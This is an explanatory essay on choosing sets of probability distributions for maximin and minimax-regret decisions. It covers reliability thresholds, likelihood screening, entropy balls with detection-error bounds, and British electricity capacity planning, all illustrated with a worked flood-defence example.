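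Weirich's *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* describes Gärdenfors and Sahlin's procedure. The decision-maker begins with every distribution that the available information doesn't rule out. These are candidates for the objective chances, like the chances in a textbook dice game. The decision-maker then ranks them by epistemic reliability, which depends on the weight of the evidence behind each. A distribution based on careful statistical testing is more reliable than one based on guesswork. The decision-maker discards the distributions below a chosen threshold, finds each option's lowest expected utility under those that remain, and picks the option for which it is highest. Gärdenfors and Sahlin call this last step maximin expected utility.

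Suppose the town has three models of future flooding. One extrapolates from a long tidal record, one adds rising seas, and one assumes that an ice sheet collapses by a mechanism few scientists have studied. The engineers consider the tidal model the most reliable and the ice-sheet model the least. The illustrative figures below use cost as the measure of disutility.

| Model | A, B, C | Light | Medium | Heavy |
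|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal record | 70%, 25%, 5% | 25 | 20.75 | 50.5 |
| Rising seas | 50%, 35%, 15% | 59 | 40.25 | 51.5 |
| Ice-sheet collapse | 30%, 30%, 40% | 132 | 87.5 | 54 |

If the threshold is low enough to admit all three models, the highest expected costs are 132, 87.5 and 54, and the town builds the heavy wall. If the threshold is high enough to exclude the ice-sheet model, the highest expected costs are 59, 40.25 and 51.5, and the town builds the medium defence. The decision changes because the engineers require more support before taking a model into account, even though their view of each model is the same.

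Evidence doesn't determine the threshold. In the scheme Weirich describes, it reflects the decision-maker's willingness to take an epistemic risk, the risk of excluding the correct distribution. A bolder person sets it higher and keeps fewer distributions. Someone bold enough to keep only one minimises expected cost, while someone with no relevant information who excludes nothing guards against the worst scenario. But the rule prescribes caution about the risk of a bad outcome, which Weirich calls pragmatic risk, by always using the lowest expected utility.

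The threshold would work equally well with expected regret. Maximin expected utility and minimax expected regret agree in the three-model example, but they can disagree elsewhere. If the only limit is a cap of k on the probability of extreme flooding, Medium's largest expected cost is 15 + 185k and Heavy's is 50 + 10k. Maximin expected utility therefore switches to the heavy wall at a cap of 20%, compared with 31% for minimax expected regret. The main reason for the difference is that regret subtracts the 60 million that an extreme flood costs even behind the heavy wall. For any cap between 20% and 31%, engineers who agree about the admissible probabilities would build different defences depending on the rule they used.

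Weirich also finds a partition problem in the procedure. Gärdenfors and Sahlin say their rule gives consistent results when the analyst describes the future less finely, but Weirich replies that it does not always do so. If the analyst merges serious and extreme flooding into one scenario with an average cost, the worst case becomes milder without any change in the facts. Weirich therefore assumes that they intend scenarios detailed enough that each option has a fixed outcome in each scenario.

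Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1983), in *Decision making with unreliable probabilities*, later compared the theory with experimental evidence on choice under ambiguity. Such evidence can show that people care how well supported a probability is, but a flood planner can't use it to decide where to put the threshold.

### A set derived from preferences

Economists reached a similar rule by asking what preferences would make a person choose as though guarding against a set of distributions. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, lists conditions on a person's ranking of options. Several are standard: the person can rank any two options, the rankings never form a cycle, and an option that is at least as good in every state of the world ranks at least as high.

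Two of the conditions concern mixtures, in which a chance device decides which of two options the person gets. In the standard theory, mixing two options with the same third option never changes how the person ranks them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option gives the same result in every state, because mixing with anything else could work as a hedge. They also require uncertainty aversion, meaning that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why this is attractive, since a person who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or green has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

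By the theorem, a person satisfies the conditions if and only if maximin expected utility, applied with some set of distributions and some scale of utility, reproduces their whole ranking. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, only one such set is closed and convex (roughly, it has no gaps and includes its boundary). Suppose someone values a bet on red from the unknown urn the same as a known 40% chance of the same prize, and values a bet on green the same way. The probabilities of red in the set then range from 40% to 60%.

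That range comes from the person's choices, so it can't explain or justify them. Gilboa and Schmeidler don't say what evidence should put a distribution in the set or keep it out. The range also combines information with caution. The person might have grounds to rule out anything outside 40% to 60%, or might have no grounds and dislike ambiguity less than the rule would suggest. A town council might discover its set by considering hypothetical bets on tides, but it would learn how it is inclined to choose. The engineers would still have to say whether the evidence supports those inclinations.

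Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a second interpretation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under this interpretation, their theorem supports Wald's minimax rule, which they distinguish from Savage's minimax regret. Halpern and Leung credit Hayashi and Stoye with axioms for minimax expected regret. Those axioms likewise concern preferences, so they give planners who use regret no better guidance on how to choose the set.

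### Removing distributions with data

The usual way of updating a credal set on data can leave the set too wide. The analyst updates each distribution separately and discards only those that had ruled out the observation. In the cupcake example, suppose a passer-by reports that the first 990 cakes are intact. If ten cakes are broken, they must be exactly the last ten, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. Yet the hypothesis that ten are broken remains in the set with the same standing as the hypothesis that one is, because the report is possible under both.

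In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) model decision-makers whose confidence changes as they learn. In their model, a theory consists of initial beliefs about the fixed features of the environment and an account of how those features produce the observations. The decision-maker compares theories by likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each theory, and keeps only those whose likelihood is at least a fixed fraction of the best theory's. Halpern and Leung call this fraction α and note that it lies between 0 and 1.

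Suppose ten towns on the same coast have faced conditions like those the planner expects, and one of them had extreme flooding. Four theories put the chance of extreme flooding in such a town at 5%, 10%, 25% and 40%. If flooding is independent across towns, a theory that puts this chance at q implies a probability of 10q(1 − q)⁹ that exactly one of the ten towns has extreme flooding.

| Chance of extreme flooding | Probability of one flood in ten towns | Ratio to the best theory |
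|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.315 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.387 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 0.040 | 0.10 |

With α at 0.2, the engineers drop the 40% theory. If they leave open how the remaining probability divides between mild and serious flooding, Medium's worst expected regret is 42.5. Heavy's is 47.5, because every theory they keep gives extreme flooding at least a 5% chance. The town therefore builds the medium defence. With the same record but α at 0.05, the engineers keep the 40% theory, Medium's worst expected regret rises to 62, and the town builds the heavy wall.

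Halpern and Leung consider α "somewhat arbitrary", and in this example the criticism is fair. It applies less as the record grows. With 40 towns and four extreme floods, the 40% theory's ratio falls to about 0.0001, and only someone with a very small α would keep the theory. But planners tend to use minimax regret where comparable cases are scarce, so their records are likely to be short.

Usefully, this cutoff doesn't require anyone to say how probable each theory is, because a likelihood is the probability of the data given a theory. But treating all theories alike is still a substantive decision. If the engineers gave the four theories equal probabilities before seeing the record and then applied Bayes' rule, the resulting probabilities would have the same ratios as in the table. An engineer with strong physical reasons to expect a 40% chance would want more evidence before giving that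 theory up.

More observations don't always narrow the set to one distribution. Epstein and Schneider describe an urn of five balls. A coin toss decides the colour of one ball, and the other four include at least one black and one white. If the urn stays the same, someone who keeps drawing balls and putting them back can learn its composition. In another version, the ball chosen by the coin keeps its colour, but before every draw a new administrator who knows nothing about earlier urns replaces the other four. The observer can hope to learn the colour of the ball chosen by the coin. But even if it is black, the next urn may contain two, three or four black balls. The probability of drawing black may therefore lie anywhere from 40% to 80%, however many draws the observer has seen.

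A coast resembles the second version if building, drainage and sea level change between decades in ways that nobody understands well. People can then learn something from the record about the permanent shape of the seabed, but rather little about the next decade. Epstein and Schneider's set can even grow when new information is surprising given past experience. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* describes a decision-maker whose ambiguity may persist even when the urn stays the same. That decision-maker, too, keeps only the starting distributions that pass a test against the data, which the paper calls a plausibility test.

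### Reliability as a second-order probability

One objection to grading distributions by reliability is that reliability is itself a probability, which philosophers call a second-order probability, that a distribution is correct. If so, the decision-maker could average the distributions and would not need a set. Suppose the engineers give the tidal, rising-seas and ice-sheet models probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The average distribution gives mild, serious and extreme flooding probabilities of 60%, 28.5% and 11.5%, and the expected costs are 45.9 for Light, 33.3 for Medium and 51.2 for Heavy. The town builds the medium defence without choosing a threshold.

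Halldén, in *Weight of Evidence*, traces this argument to Max Woodbury, who passed it on to Savage, who published it. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's account is vulnerable to it. According to Weirich, they encouraged readers to think of reliability as the likelihood that a distribution is the correct objective one, though they didn't define it precisely. Gärdenfors had earlier spoken, with some hesitation, of the probability of a probability.

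Sahlin's replies, as Halldén reports them, challenge the averaging. One reply is that averaging makes sense only if "probability" has the same meaning at both levels. This seems a weak defence on its own, since people often combine chances with their own uncertainty about which chance applies. Someone who thinks a coin equally likely to have a 40% or a 60% chance of heads can sensibly bet as though the chance were 50%.

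Sahlin also doubted whether bets could measure second-order probabilities. An engineer can win a bet that the town will flood, but a flood doesn't show whether its probability had been 5% or 15%. A bet on the probability might therefore never pay out. Halldén answers that investigators do test and sometimes refute claims about probabilities, and that people respond sensibly to imaginary bets. He concludes that it may be hard to find an interpretation of second-order certainty that is definitely not probabilistic.

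He nevertheless rejects the averaging, because it assumes that the probabilities are complete. An investigator may assign a minimum probability to a hypothesis and another to its negation without the two adding up to 1. The town's engineers, for example, may be able to say that the tidal model has better support than the ice-sheet model, but not that one is 60% likely to be correct and the other 10%. They can't average the models on that basis, but they can still apply a threshold, which requires only ranking the models and deciding how far down the ranking to go.

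Halldén adds that a judgment of reliability often uses new evidence. Suppose a patient hears that an operation has a mortality rate of about 1%, and then that the local surgeon has never performed it. The patient now has reason to replace the first figure, and averaging it with the new doubt would ignore what the patient has learned. Halldén also distinguishes whether an estimate is correct from whether it will survive further inquiry. A prosecutor may be fairly confident that an arrested suspect is guilty and still worry that one of twenty witnesses waiting to testify will give the suspect an alibi.

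Reliability is difficult to treat as probability when the set of distributions is large. Halpern and Leung consider a coin whose chance of heads could be any number from 1/3 to 2/3. If all these chances are equally probable, each one has a probability of zero, and any reliability threshold above zero would exclude them all. This is the same problem of division that arises with scenarios. A likelihood ratio avoids it by comparing each distribution's likelihood with the highest in the set, so the distribution with the highest likelihood always passes the cutoff. Halpern and Leung propose weighting the distributions without excluding any.

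Averaging and thresholds also lead to different choices. If the town averages the models and gives the ice-sheet model a probability of 10%, that model has little influence and the town builds the medium defence. If the town instead uses a threshold low enough to admit the ice-sheet model, that model has as much influence as the tidal model and the town builds the heavy wall. Gärdenfors and Sahlin can therefore accept that reliability is a kind of probability and still defend the threshold, but they must explain why a decision-maker who has such probabilities should use them only to admit or exclude models.

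Weirich's reading gives part of an explanation. If reliability is the likelihood of being correct, excluding the ice-sheet model carries a 10% risk of excluding the truth, and the threshold reflects how much of that risk the town will accept. But Weirich doubts that rationality requires the caution in the rest of Gärdenfors and Sahlin's procedure. He prefers the statistician I. J. Good's rule that an option is rational if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Weirich counts an option's risk as part of its outcome, so people who dislike betting on unreliable probabilities can assign such bets lower utility.

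If the costs in the three-model example already allow for the town's dislike of risk, Good's rule permits the medium defence, which is best under the tidal and rising-seas models, and the heavy wall, which is best under the ice-sheet model. It rules out only the light defence. A council that wanted a single answer would need another way to choose between the remaining two. The heavy wall is permissible only if the engineers include the ice-sheet model in the set.

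## Entropy neighbourhoods around a reference model

A credal set built from rival flood models contains only distributions that someone has thought to model. An analyst can instead start from the model they trust most and include every distribution close enough to it, whether or not anyone has a theory behind it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took this idea from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to keep working when the engineer's model of the machine is slightly wrong. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision-maker who fears that the data come from a perturbation of an approximating model. The paper uses relative entropy to limit how large the perturbation can be.

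### The ball and its worst case

The approximating model is the reference model q, which gives scenario i the probability q_i. The relative entropy of another distribution p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is zero if p and q are the same and grows as p moves away from q. If p is correct, D(p‖q) is the average strength of the evidence that one observation provides for p over q, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

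The analyst chooses a radius h and admits every p with D(p‖q) ≤ h. This set is the ball. As with any other credal set, the analyst judges each option x by its highest expected loss within the ball. If L_i(x) is the loss from option x in scenario i, the worst distribution has the form

p*_i = q_i exp(L_i(x)/λ) / Σ_j q_j exp(L_j(x)/λ).

This is exponential tilting, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that rises exponentially with the loss, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The analyst sets λ so that p* lies exactly h away from q. A smaller λ means a stronger tilt and a larger ball.

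Hansen and Sargent's decision-makers minimise the worst-case loss, as Wald did. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) describes how several economists have advised policymakers who cannot assign precise probabilities to do the same. But the formulas work equally well with regret in place of loss. In *You've Got to Be Efficient*, Adusumilli (2026) applies exponential tilting to the decision whether to approve a drug, where the loss is regret, the benefit of the right decision minus the benefit of the decision taken.

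Suppose the town's reference model gives mild, serious and extreme flooding probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the engineers choose a radius of 0.17. The medium defence has regrets of 10, 0 and 140, and the required λ is about 95. The tilt multiplies the probability of mild flooding by 1.11 and of extreme flooding by 4.37, and leaves serious flooding unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 47.5%, 21.4% and 31.1%. Medium's expected regret is then 48.3, compared with 20 under the reference model. The heavy defence has its highest regret when flooding is mild, so its tilt raises the probability of mild flooding, to about 84%. Its worst expected regret is 47.5, slightly below medium's, so the town builds the heavy defence.

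At a radius of zero, the ball contains only the reference model, so the town minimises expected cost and builds the medium defence. The choice switches to Heavy at a radius of about 0.16. From about 2.3 upwards, the ball includes a distribution that makes extreme flooding certain, so the rule matches ordinary minimax regret. As with a cap, the switch to Heavy comes much earlier when the rule uses costs instead of regrets, here at a radius of about 0.06.

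Economists also use a version with a penalty instead of a fixed radius. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on asset prices, distinguishes "constraint preferences", which place a bound on relative entropy, from "multiplier preferences", which charge for it. With multiplier preferences, the analyst admits every distribution but subtracts λ times its relative entropy from the expected loss. The worst case then has a simple value:

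max over p of [Σ p_i L_i(x) − λD(p‖q)] = λ ln Σ q_i exp(L_i(x)/λ).

The two versions produce the same tilted distributions but can lead to different choices. With λ at 95 for every option, the penalised regrets are 32.2 for Medium and 41.6 for Heavy, so the town builds the medium defence, whereas with a ball of radius 0.17 it would choose the heavy wall. The ball lets Heavy's worst case move as far from the reference as Medium's, even though the move adds little to Heavy's regret. In the multiplier version, Heavy's worst case stays closer to the reference because moving that far would add more penalty than regret. The multiplier version switches to Heavy only when λ falls below about 61.

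### How the reference probability returns

The engineers who used a cap on extreme flooding had to decide whether its probability could be as high as 31%. The ball seems to spare them that question, since they choose only a distance. But the distance starts from a probability. If the reference model gives extreme flooding a probability of q, the highest probability c that the ball admits for it solves

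c ln(c/q) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − q)) = h.

In the table, the radius stays at 0.17 and only the reference probability of extreme flooding changes. In each row, mild flooding is twice as likely as serious flooding under the reference model. The last four columns give the worst expected regrets and the selected defence.

| Reference probability | Highest admitted | Light | Medium | Heavy | Selected |
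|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 80.9 | 48.3 | 47.5 | Heavy |
| 1% | 11% | 34.6 | 21.6 | 48.6 | Medium |
| 0% | 0% | 15.5 | 9.1 | 48.7 | Medium |

Using the same costs, rule and radius, an engineer who puts the probability of extreme flooding at 10% builds the heavy wall, while a colleague who puts it at 1% builds the medium defence. The planner therefore has to supply a subjective probability, and an opponent of the wall can question the 10% just as a hydrogen company could question an official's 0.3.

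The entropy ball makes the answer less sensitive to the reference probability. A reference probability of one in a million allows values up to about 1.9%, so engineers whose estimates differ by a factor of 100,000 end up with upper limits that differ by a factor of about 16. This helps when estimates of rare events are rough. But the ball raises small probabilities by a much larger factor than large ones, and some engineers might think it absurd to treat a one-in-a-million event as though its probability could be 1.9%.

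If the reference model gives extreme flooding zero probability, the engineers can't bring it back by widening the ball, however far they go. When p gives a scenario some probability and q gives it none, the ratio p_i/q_i is infinite, and so is the relative entropy. A model can give a scenario zero probability for poor reasons. A model fitted to the frequencies in a short tidal record gives zero to any flood the record doesn't contain, and a simulation gives zero to any mechanism its programmers left out. The obvious repair is to give every listed scenario at least a small probability, but someone has to choose that minimum. A minimum of one in a thousand would let the ball admit a probability of up to about 5.6% for extreme flooding, roughly three times as much as a minimum of one in a million would.

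Splitting extreme flooding into more versions doesn't change the result, just as it doesn't under a cap on the whole event, because tilting multiplies the probabilities of all versions with the same regrets by the same factor.

### Setting the radius by detection error

The radius needs a justification too. Hansen and Sargent propose that a decision-maker should guard against models that the available data could not easily distinguish from the reference. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, argue that economic theorists had avoided this problem by giving the people in their models an unlimited history of observations from which to learn the truth. Real statisticians have limited data, so they remain unsure which model is correct.

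They measure that doubt by the detection error probability. A statistician who picks whichever of two models makes the data more likely can make two mistakes, choosing the alternative when the reference is correct or choosing the reference when the alternative is correct. The detection error probability is the average of the chances of these two mistakes. It is near zero if the statistician can almost always pick the right model from the data, and 50% if the data are no help at all.

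Suppose the data show only whether one town has an extreme flood. The reference model puts the chance at 10% and the alternative at 31%. The statistician picks the alternative after an extreme flood and the reference otherwise. The chance of a mistake is 10% if the reference is correct and about 69% if the alternative is, so the average is about 39%.

Normally distributed observations give an exact formula. Take n independent observations with a known standard deviation σ, and two models whose means differ by δ. The relative entropy of the whole sample is h = nδ²/(2σ²). The statistician picks the model whose mean is closer to the sample average, and the detection error probability is

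Φ(−√(h/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For h = 0.17 it is about 39%. If the highest tide of the year has a standard deviation of 20 cm, for example, someone with a 50-year record would confuse two models about this often if their average tides differed by 1.65 cm.

Because h refers to the whole sample, more data mean a smaller ball for each future decision. Suppose the engineers have records from ten comparable, independent towns. Dividing a total of 0.17 among them gives 0.017 per town. Around a reference of 10%, a ball of that size admits a probability of extreme flooding of at most 16%, compared with 31% when the data came from one town. A direct calculation for ten towns confirms that a statistician would confuse 10% with 16% about 39% of the time.

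The engineers must still decide how low a detection error probability can be before they stop worrying about a model. The table uses the ten towns and the 60%, 30% and 10% reference model. The normal formula is an approximation for floods, but it is fairly close here.

| Lowest error probability admitted | Radius for the whole record | Radius per town | Highest probability of extreme flooding | Selected |
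|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.13 | 0.013 | 15% | Medium |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.055 | 21% | Medium |
| 20% | 1.42 | 0.142 | 29% | Medium |
| 10% | 3.28 | 0.328 | 41% | Heavy |

Engineers build the medium defence if they guard only against models they would confuse with the reference at least 20% of the time, and the heavy wall if they lower that figure to 10%. No statistical theory determines which figure is right, much as Epstein and Schneider's method does not fix the likelihood ratio at which to drop a theory.

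There is still a good case for the method. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem left open where a set of distributions should come from. Anderson and colleagues offer a workable way to specify one, using detection error to surround a single model with "empirically plausible but vaguely specified alternatives". People who disagree about the future can agree on how many towns have kept records, and then calculate what could be detected from those records. The analyst doesn't have to describe every way in which the reference could be wrong. An error rate is also easier to discuss than a relative entropy of 0.17, which means little to most people. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use these error probabilities to constrain how much robustness a decision-maker should want.

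Limiting the amount of doubt matters in research on asset prices. QuantEcon's lecture describes work by Thomas Tallarini, who could reconcile returns on shares and safe bonds with consumption data only by giving investors a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 in one model and 75 in another. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such high figures in people's insurance choices or in the extra pay for risky jobs. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent answered in 2009 that the same prices could come from investors who are only moderately averse to risk but doubt their model of consumption growth. Enough doubt might explain almost any price, so this answer is convincing only if the doubt is modest, which detection error gives a way to check.

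### Where the test sets no bound

Detection error can rule out models only when there are data that bear on the question. To calculate it, Anderson and colleagues take the likelihood ratio or 1, whichever is smaller, average it under the reference model, and halve the result. With no data the ratio is always 1, so the error is 50% for every alternative, including a model in which extreme flooding is certain. Every model then passes, whatever error rate the engineers choose.

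Even a long record can't distinguish models that differ only about the future. Suppose an alternative model gives the same probabilities as the reference model for every tide up to 2040, but then includes an ice sheet collapse. Today's records are equally likely under both models, so the detection error probability is 50%, whether the records cover ten years or a thousand. Anderson and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the same equations govern the past and the future in the models they compare. Planners who turn to minimax regret often can't assume that the same equations will continue to hold, and for unprecedented events, including those that worry analysts of advanced AI, there may be no relevant record.

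Adusumilli's drug example has the same structure. Alice must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States, but the trial took place only in Pennsylvania. She has no formal basis for judging how well the effect there represents the effect elsewhere, and enrolling more patients in Pennsylvania would not give her one. Adusumilli therefore treats the radius as a constant that reflects Alice's aversion to ambiguity. That may be the honest choice, but the radius is then no longer tied to data, and that tie was what made the method attractive.

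Adusumilli proves that in large samples, the radius, which limits how far the statistical model may be from the truth, does not change the best decision rule for estimating a quantity or for choosing whether to approve a treatment. The result depends on the losses and the possible model errors both being symmetric around the quantity of interest. The flood table lacks this symmetry, because building too little can cost the town far more than building too much.

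Even without a bound from data, the analyst cannot admit every possible model. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the set of possible errors in a model is too large, there may be little useful to say about the decision. In the flood example, an unlimited ball would again let people compete to describe the worst future.

Being hard to detect differs from being plausible in two further ways. The engineers may have physical reasons to reject a model that the records could never refute, such as one in which the sea starts falling next year, and relative entropy ignores those reasons. The test also gives no grounds for excluding scenarios with a reference probability of zero. Suppose the reference gives extreme flooding zero probability and an alternative gives it 21%. With data from one town, the test's average error is half of 0% plus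 79%, or about 39%, the same as for the pair of models with 10% and 31%. Yet the ball includes the alternative in that pair and excludes this one. Relative entropy, the chosen measure of distance, excludes it because a single extreme flood would refute the reference with certainty.

### Separating ambiguity from misspecification

A single reference model is an awkward starting point for a town whose engineers take several models seriously. In later work, Hansen and Sargent distinguish structured models, which have a scientific or economic rationale, from unstructured ones, which are merely statistically close to a structured model. Ambiguity is not knowing which structured model is right, while a concern about misspecification is the suspicion that all of them are wrong. *Structured Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2020) considers plans under all the structured models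 and also under unstructured alternatives, which it restricts by relative entropy. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, they present the wider project as a way to decide prudently under "deep uncertainties".

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, supply axioms for this approach. Their decision-maker has a set Q of structured models, such as the climate models a government consults. In the version that uses relative entropy, written here for losses, the value of option x is

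max over p of [Σ p_i L_i(x) − λ min over q in Q of D(p‖q)].

The decision-maker considers every distribution p but penalizes each one according to its distance from the nearest structured model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a "protective belt" and measure their plausibility by their closeness to Q. If λ is infinite, the belt disappears and the decision-maker guards only against the worst model in Q, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A decision-maker can therefore be cautious about which model is right without worrying that all of them are wrong, or the reverse. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) applies the same separation to game theory, where each player has a set of models of how the others play and takes none of them literally.

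The belt can undo a decision about which models to admit. Suppose the engineers reject the ice-sheet model as unreliable and keep the tidal and rising-seas models as their structured set. Without a belt, the worst expected regrets are 26 for Medium and 43.75 for Heavy, so the town builds the medium defence. If the engineers then add a belt by drawing a ball of radius 0.17 around each model, Medium's worst expected regret rises to about 58, while Heavy's cannot exceed 50, so the town builds the heavy wall. The ball around the rising-seas model includes models that give extreme flooding a probability of up to 39%, almost the 40% in the rejected ice-sheet model. At a radius of 0.2, the ice-sheet model is back in the set as an unstructured alternative, without anyone having to justify including it.

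Adding a structured model to Q can also bring back scenarios excluded for having zero probability, because relative entropy is measured from the nearest model in Q. If the tidal model gives a scenario no probability, the belt can still reach it as long as the rising-seas model gives it some, but the penalty stays infinite if every structured model gives it zero. Where the distances are finite, a ball around the tidal model needs a radius of 0.63 to reach the ice-sheet model, compared with 0.19 around the rising-seas model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues take Q as given, so their axioms don't settle whether the engineers should include the rising-seas model.

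## Expert screening in British electricity planning

Caps, reliability thresholds and entropy balls all use explicit probability distributions, but Britain's electricity system operator has long recommended how much generating capacity to buy without giving its scenarios any probabilities. Its engineers list scenarios they consider credible, and a panel of independent experts scrutinises the list. The operator then uses least-worst regret (the British name for minimax regret) to decide how many gigawatts to recommend. Because its reports are public, statisticians have been able to work out how much the recommendation depended on the choice of scenarios.

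### How Britain decides how much capacity to buy

The government holds auctions in which it pays companies to have electricity capacity available in a future year. One is held about four years ahead and another about a year ahead. The system operator recommends a capacity target for each in its annual Electricity Capacity Report. The operator was National Grid in 2015 and is now the National Energy System Operator (NESO).

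Before NESO finishes the report, it shows its modelling to a four-member panel that scrutinises the models, inputs and results for the government. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) says it made 107 recommendations between 2014 and 2025 and that the operator has acted on most of them. The panel has no remit to say how reliable the supply should be or what it should cost, and ministers set the targets. In *Security of Electricity Supply*, a letter to NESO about the 2026 auctions, the minister mentions reviewing both the operator's report and the panel's advice (Shanks, 2026).

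The operator's list has traditionally combined a few core scenarios with "sensitivities". The core scenarios describe different paths for the electricity system and for demand. Each sensitivity varies one feature of a core scenario, such as the severity of the winter or the output of wind and solar power. The panel discusses with NESO which sensitivities should enter the least-worst regret calculation.

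"Credible" can mean several things at this stage. *Energy system planning using minimax regret* (Anderson, 2022) reproduces the operator's summary of four core scenarios, which describes one as the "slowest credible decarbonisation" and another as the fastest. Those labels don't define how unlikely a slower path would have to be before it stopped being credible. The operator can use weather records to choose a cold winter to plan for, but in doing so it also chooses how rare a winter to prepare for.

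The panel also presumes that NESO, the operator, will lean slightly towards buying too much capacity, because a blackout would hurt its reputation and it pays none of the cost of a surplus. The panel has seen no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position. Still, adding a harsh sensitivity is an easy way to raise a target, and an outsider would find it hard to tell excessive caution from ordinary engineering judgment.

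NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool* confirms that the operator historically used least-worst regret to choose long-term network projects as well. Anderson, in slides about his work with Stan Zachary, says the operator used it for all decisions. The reasons he gives for this are the usual ones that attract public planners to the rule. Zachary adds a political reason, that it can be inappropriate for a planner to second-guess decisions politicians have yet to make. For example, if NESO gave hydrogen heating a probability of 30%, it would be publishing a forecast of what its own government would do.

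### The 2015 capacity report

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, reworked the calculation in the 2015 report, which recommended a capacity for winter 2019–20. National Grid had considered 19 scenarios: four core scenarios of its own, a reference scenario from the Department of Energy and Climate Change, and 14 sensitivities.

For each scenario i, the annual cost of securing x megawatts was

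C_i(x) = £17,000 × U_i(x) + £49,000 × x.

Here U_i(x) is the expected amount of energy, in megawatt-hours, that consumers would want but not receive over the winter. National Grid valued each lost megawatt-hour at £17,000 and put the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt a year. Because U_i(x) is an average over the possible balances of supply and demand within scenario i, the calculation used probabilities within each scenario, but it assigned none to the scenarios themselves.

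An extra megawatt of capacity supplies one more megawatt-hour in every hour of shortage, so its annual value is £17,000 multiplied by the expected hours of shortage per year. Buying more capacity is worthwhile until that value falls to the £49,000 annual cost of a megawatt, which happens at 49,000/17,000, or about 2.88 hours a year. The government's reliability standard is 3 hours, so if National Grid had known which scenario would happen, it would have chosen almost the same capacity whether it aimed to minimise cost or to meet the standard.

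National Grid worked out the capacity that would just meet the standard in each scenario and treated those 19 figures as its options. Least-worst regret analysis gave 47.9 GW. Zachary allowed any capacity and got 47.8 GW, a difference he considers negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

This answer depended only on two of the sensitivities, Slow Progression Low Demand, which needed little capacity, and Consumer Power Cold, which needed a lot. The other 17 scenarios, including all five core ones, could have been changed or removed without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than these two. National Grid dropped the department's scenario from the final analysis because its recommendation had to be independent of government, and the answer stayed the same.

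### Why two scenarios settle the answer

Zachary notes that the expected shortfall falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises, at a similar rate in every scenario. If m_i is the best capacity for scenario i, c is the annual cost of a gigawatt and λ is the rate at which the shortfall declines, the regret is approximately

R_i(x) = (c/λ) [exp(−λ(x − m_i)) − 1 + λ(x − m_i)].

The table uses this formula with c at £49 million and λ at 0.5 per gigawatt. The best capacities for the low, middle and cold scenarios are 45.0, 47.5 and 49.7 GW. These settings are illustrative, chosen so that the rule reproduces the answer of 47.8 GW. Regrets are in millions of pounds a year.

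| Capacity (GW) | Low demand | Middle | Cold winter | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.0 | 10 | 36 | 344 | 344 |
| 47.0 | 36 | 3 | 148 | 148 |
| 47.8 | 63 | 1 | 62 | 63 |
| 48.5 | 91 | 10 | 22 | 91 |
| 49.7 | 142 | 42 | 0 | 142 |

The largest regret is lowest at the capacity where the low-demand and cold-winter regret curves cross. The middle scenario's regret there is only £1 million, so deleting that scenario would not change the capacity chosen. If the panel instead rejected the cold winter as too extreme, the chosen capacity would fall to about 46.4 GW, and the country would spend about £69 million a year less on it.

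Zachary proves that some pair of scenarios gives the same least-worst regret answer as the whole list whenever the options form a continuous range and each scenario's cost curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. The curves are convex here because each extra gigawatt prevents less shortfall than the one before.

The proof starts at the capacity x* where the largest regret is as small as possible. At least one scenario has that largest regret at x*. Suppose its regret rises with capacity, as it does for low demand. If every other scenario with the same regret at x* also had a rising curve, the planner could buy slightly less capacity and reduce them all. But x* is already the best capacity, so some scenario with equal regret must have a curve that is flat or falling at x*. By convexity, buying more makes the first scenario's regret larger, and buying less makes the other's larger.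 A planner who considered only these two scenarios would therefore also choose x*. (If the first scenario's curve is flat at x*, that scenario settles the answer without a partner.)

Similar reasoning lies behind Anderson and Zachary's result that n + 1 scenarios are enough to determine a decision about n quantities. A planner setting the capacities of two cables can change them in any combination, and at the best pair of capacities, each possible change must fail to be an improvement because of at least one scenario. Three suitably placed scenarios can rule out every change between them. The general proof uses a theorem by Constantin Carathéodory. The proof requires the set of permitted options to be convex, the best answer to be unique for every subset of scenarios, and each regret function to be quasiconvex, which means that if two options keep a scenario's regret below some level, so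 does any mixture of the two.

They also show which scenarios matter when the main difference between them is the average level of demand. The planner can delete any scenario whose demands are a weighted average of the demands in other scenarios. If the planner is setting a single quantity, only the scenarios with the lowest and highest demand remain. A panel could therefore improve the scenarios in between without changing the recommendation.

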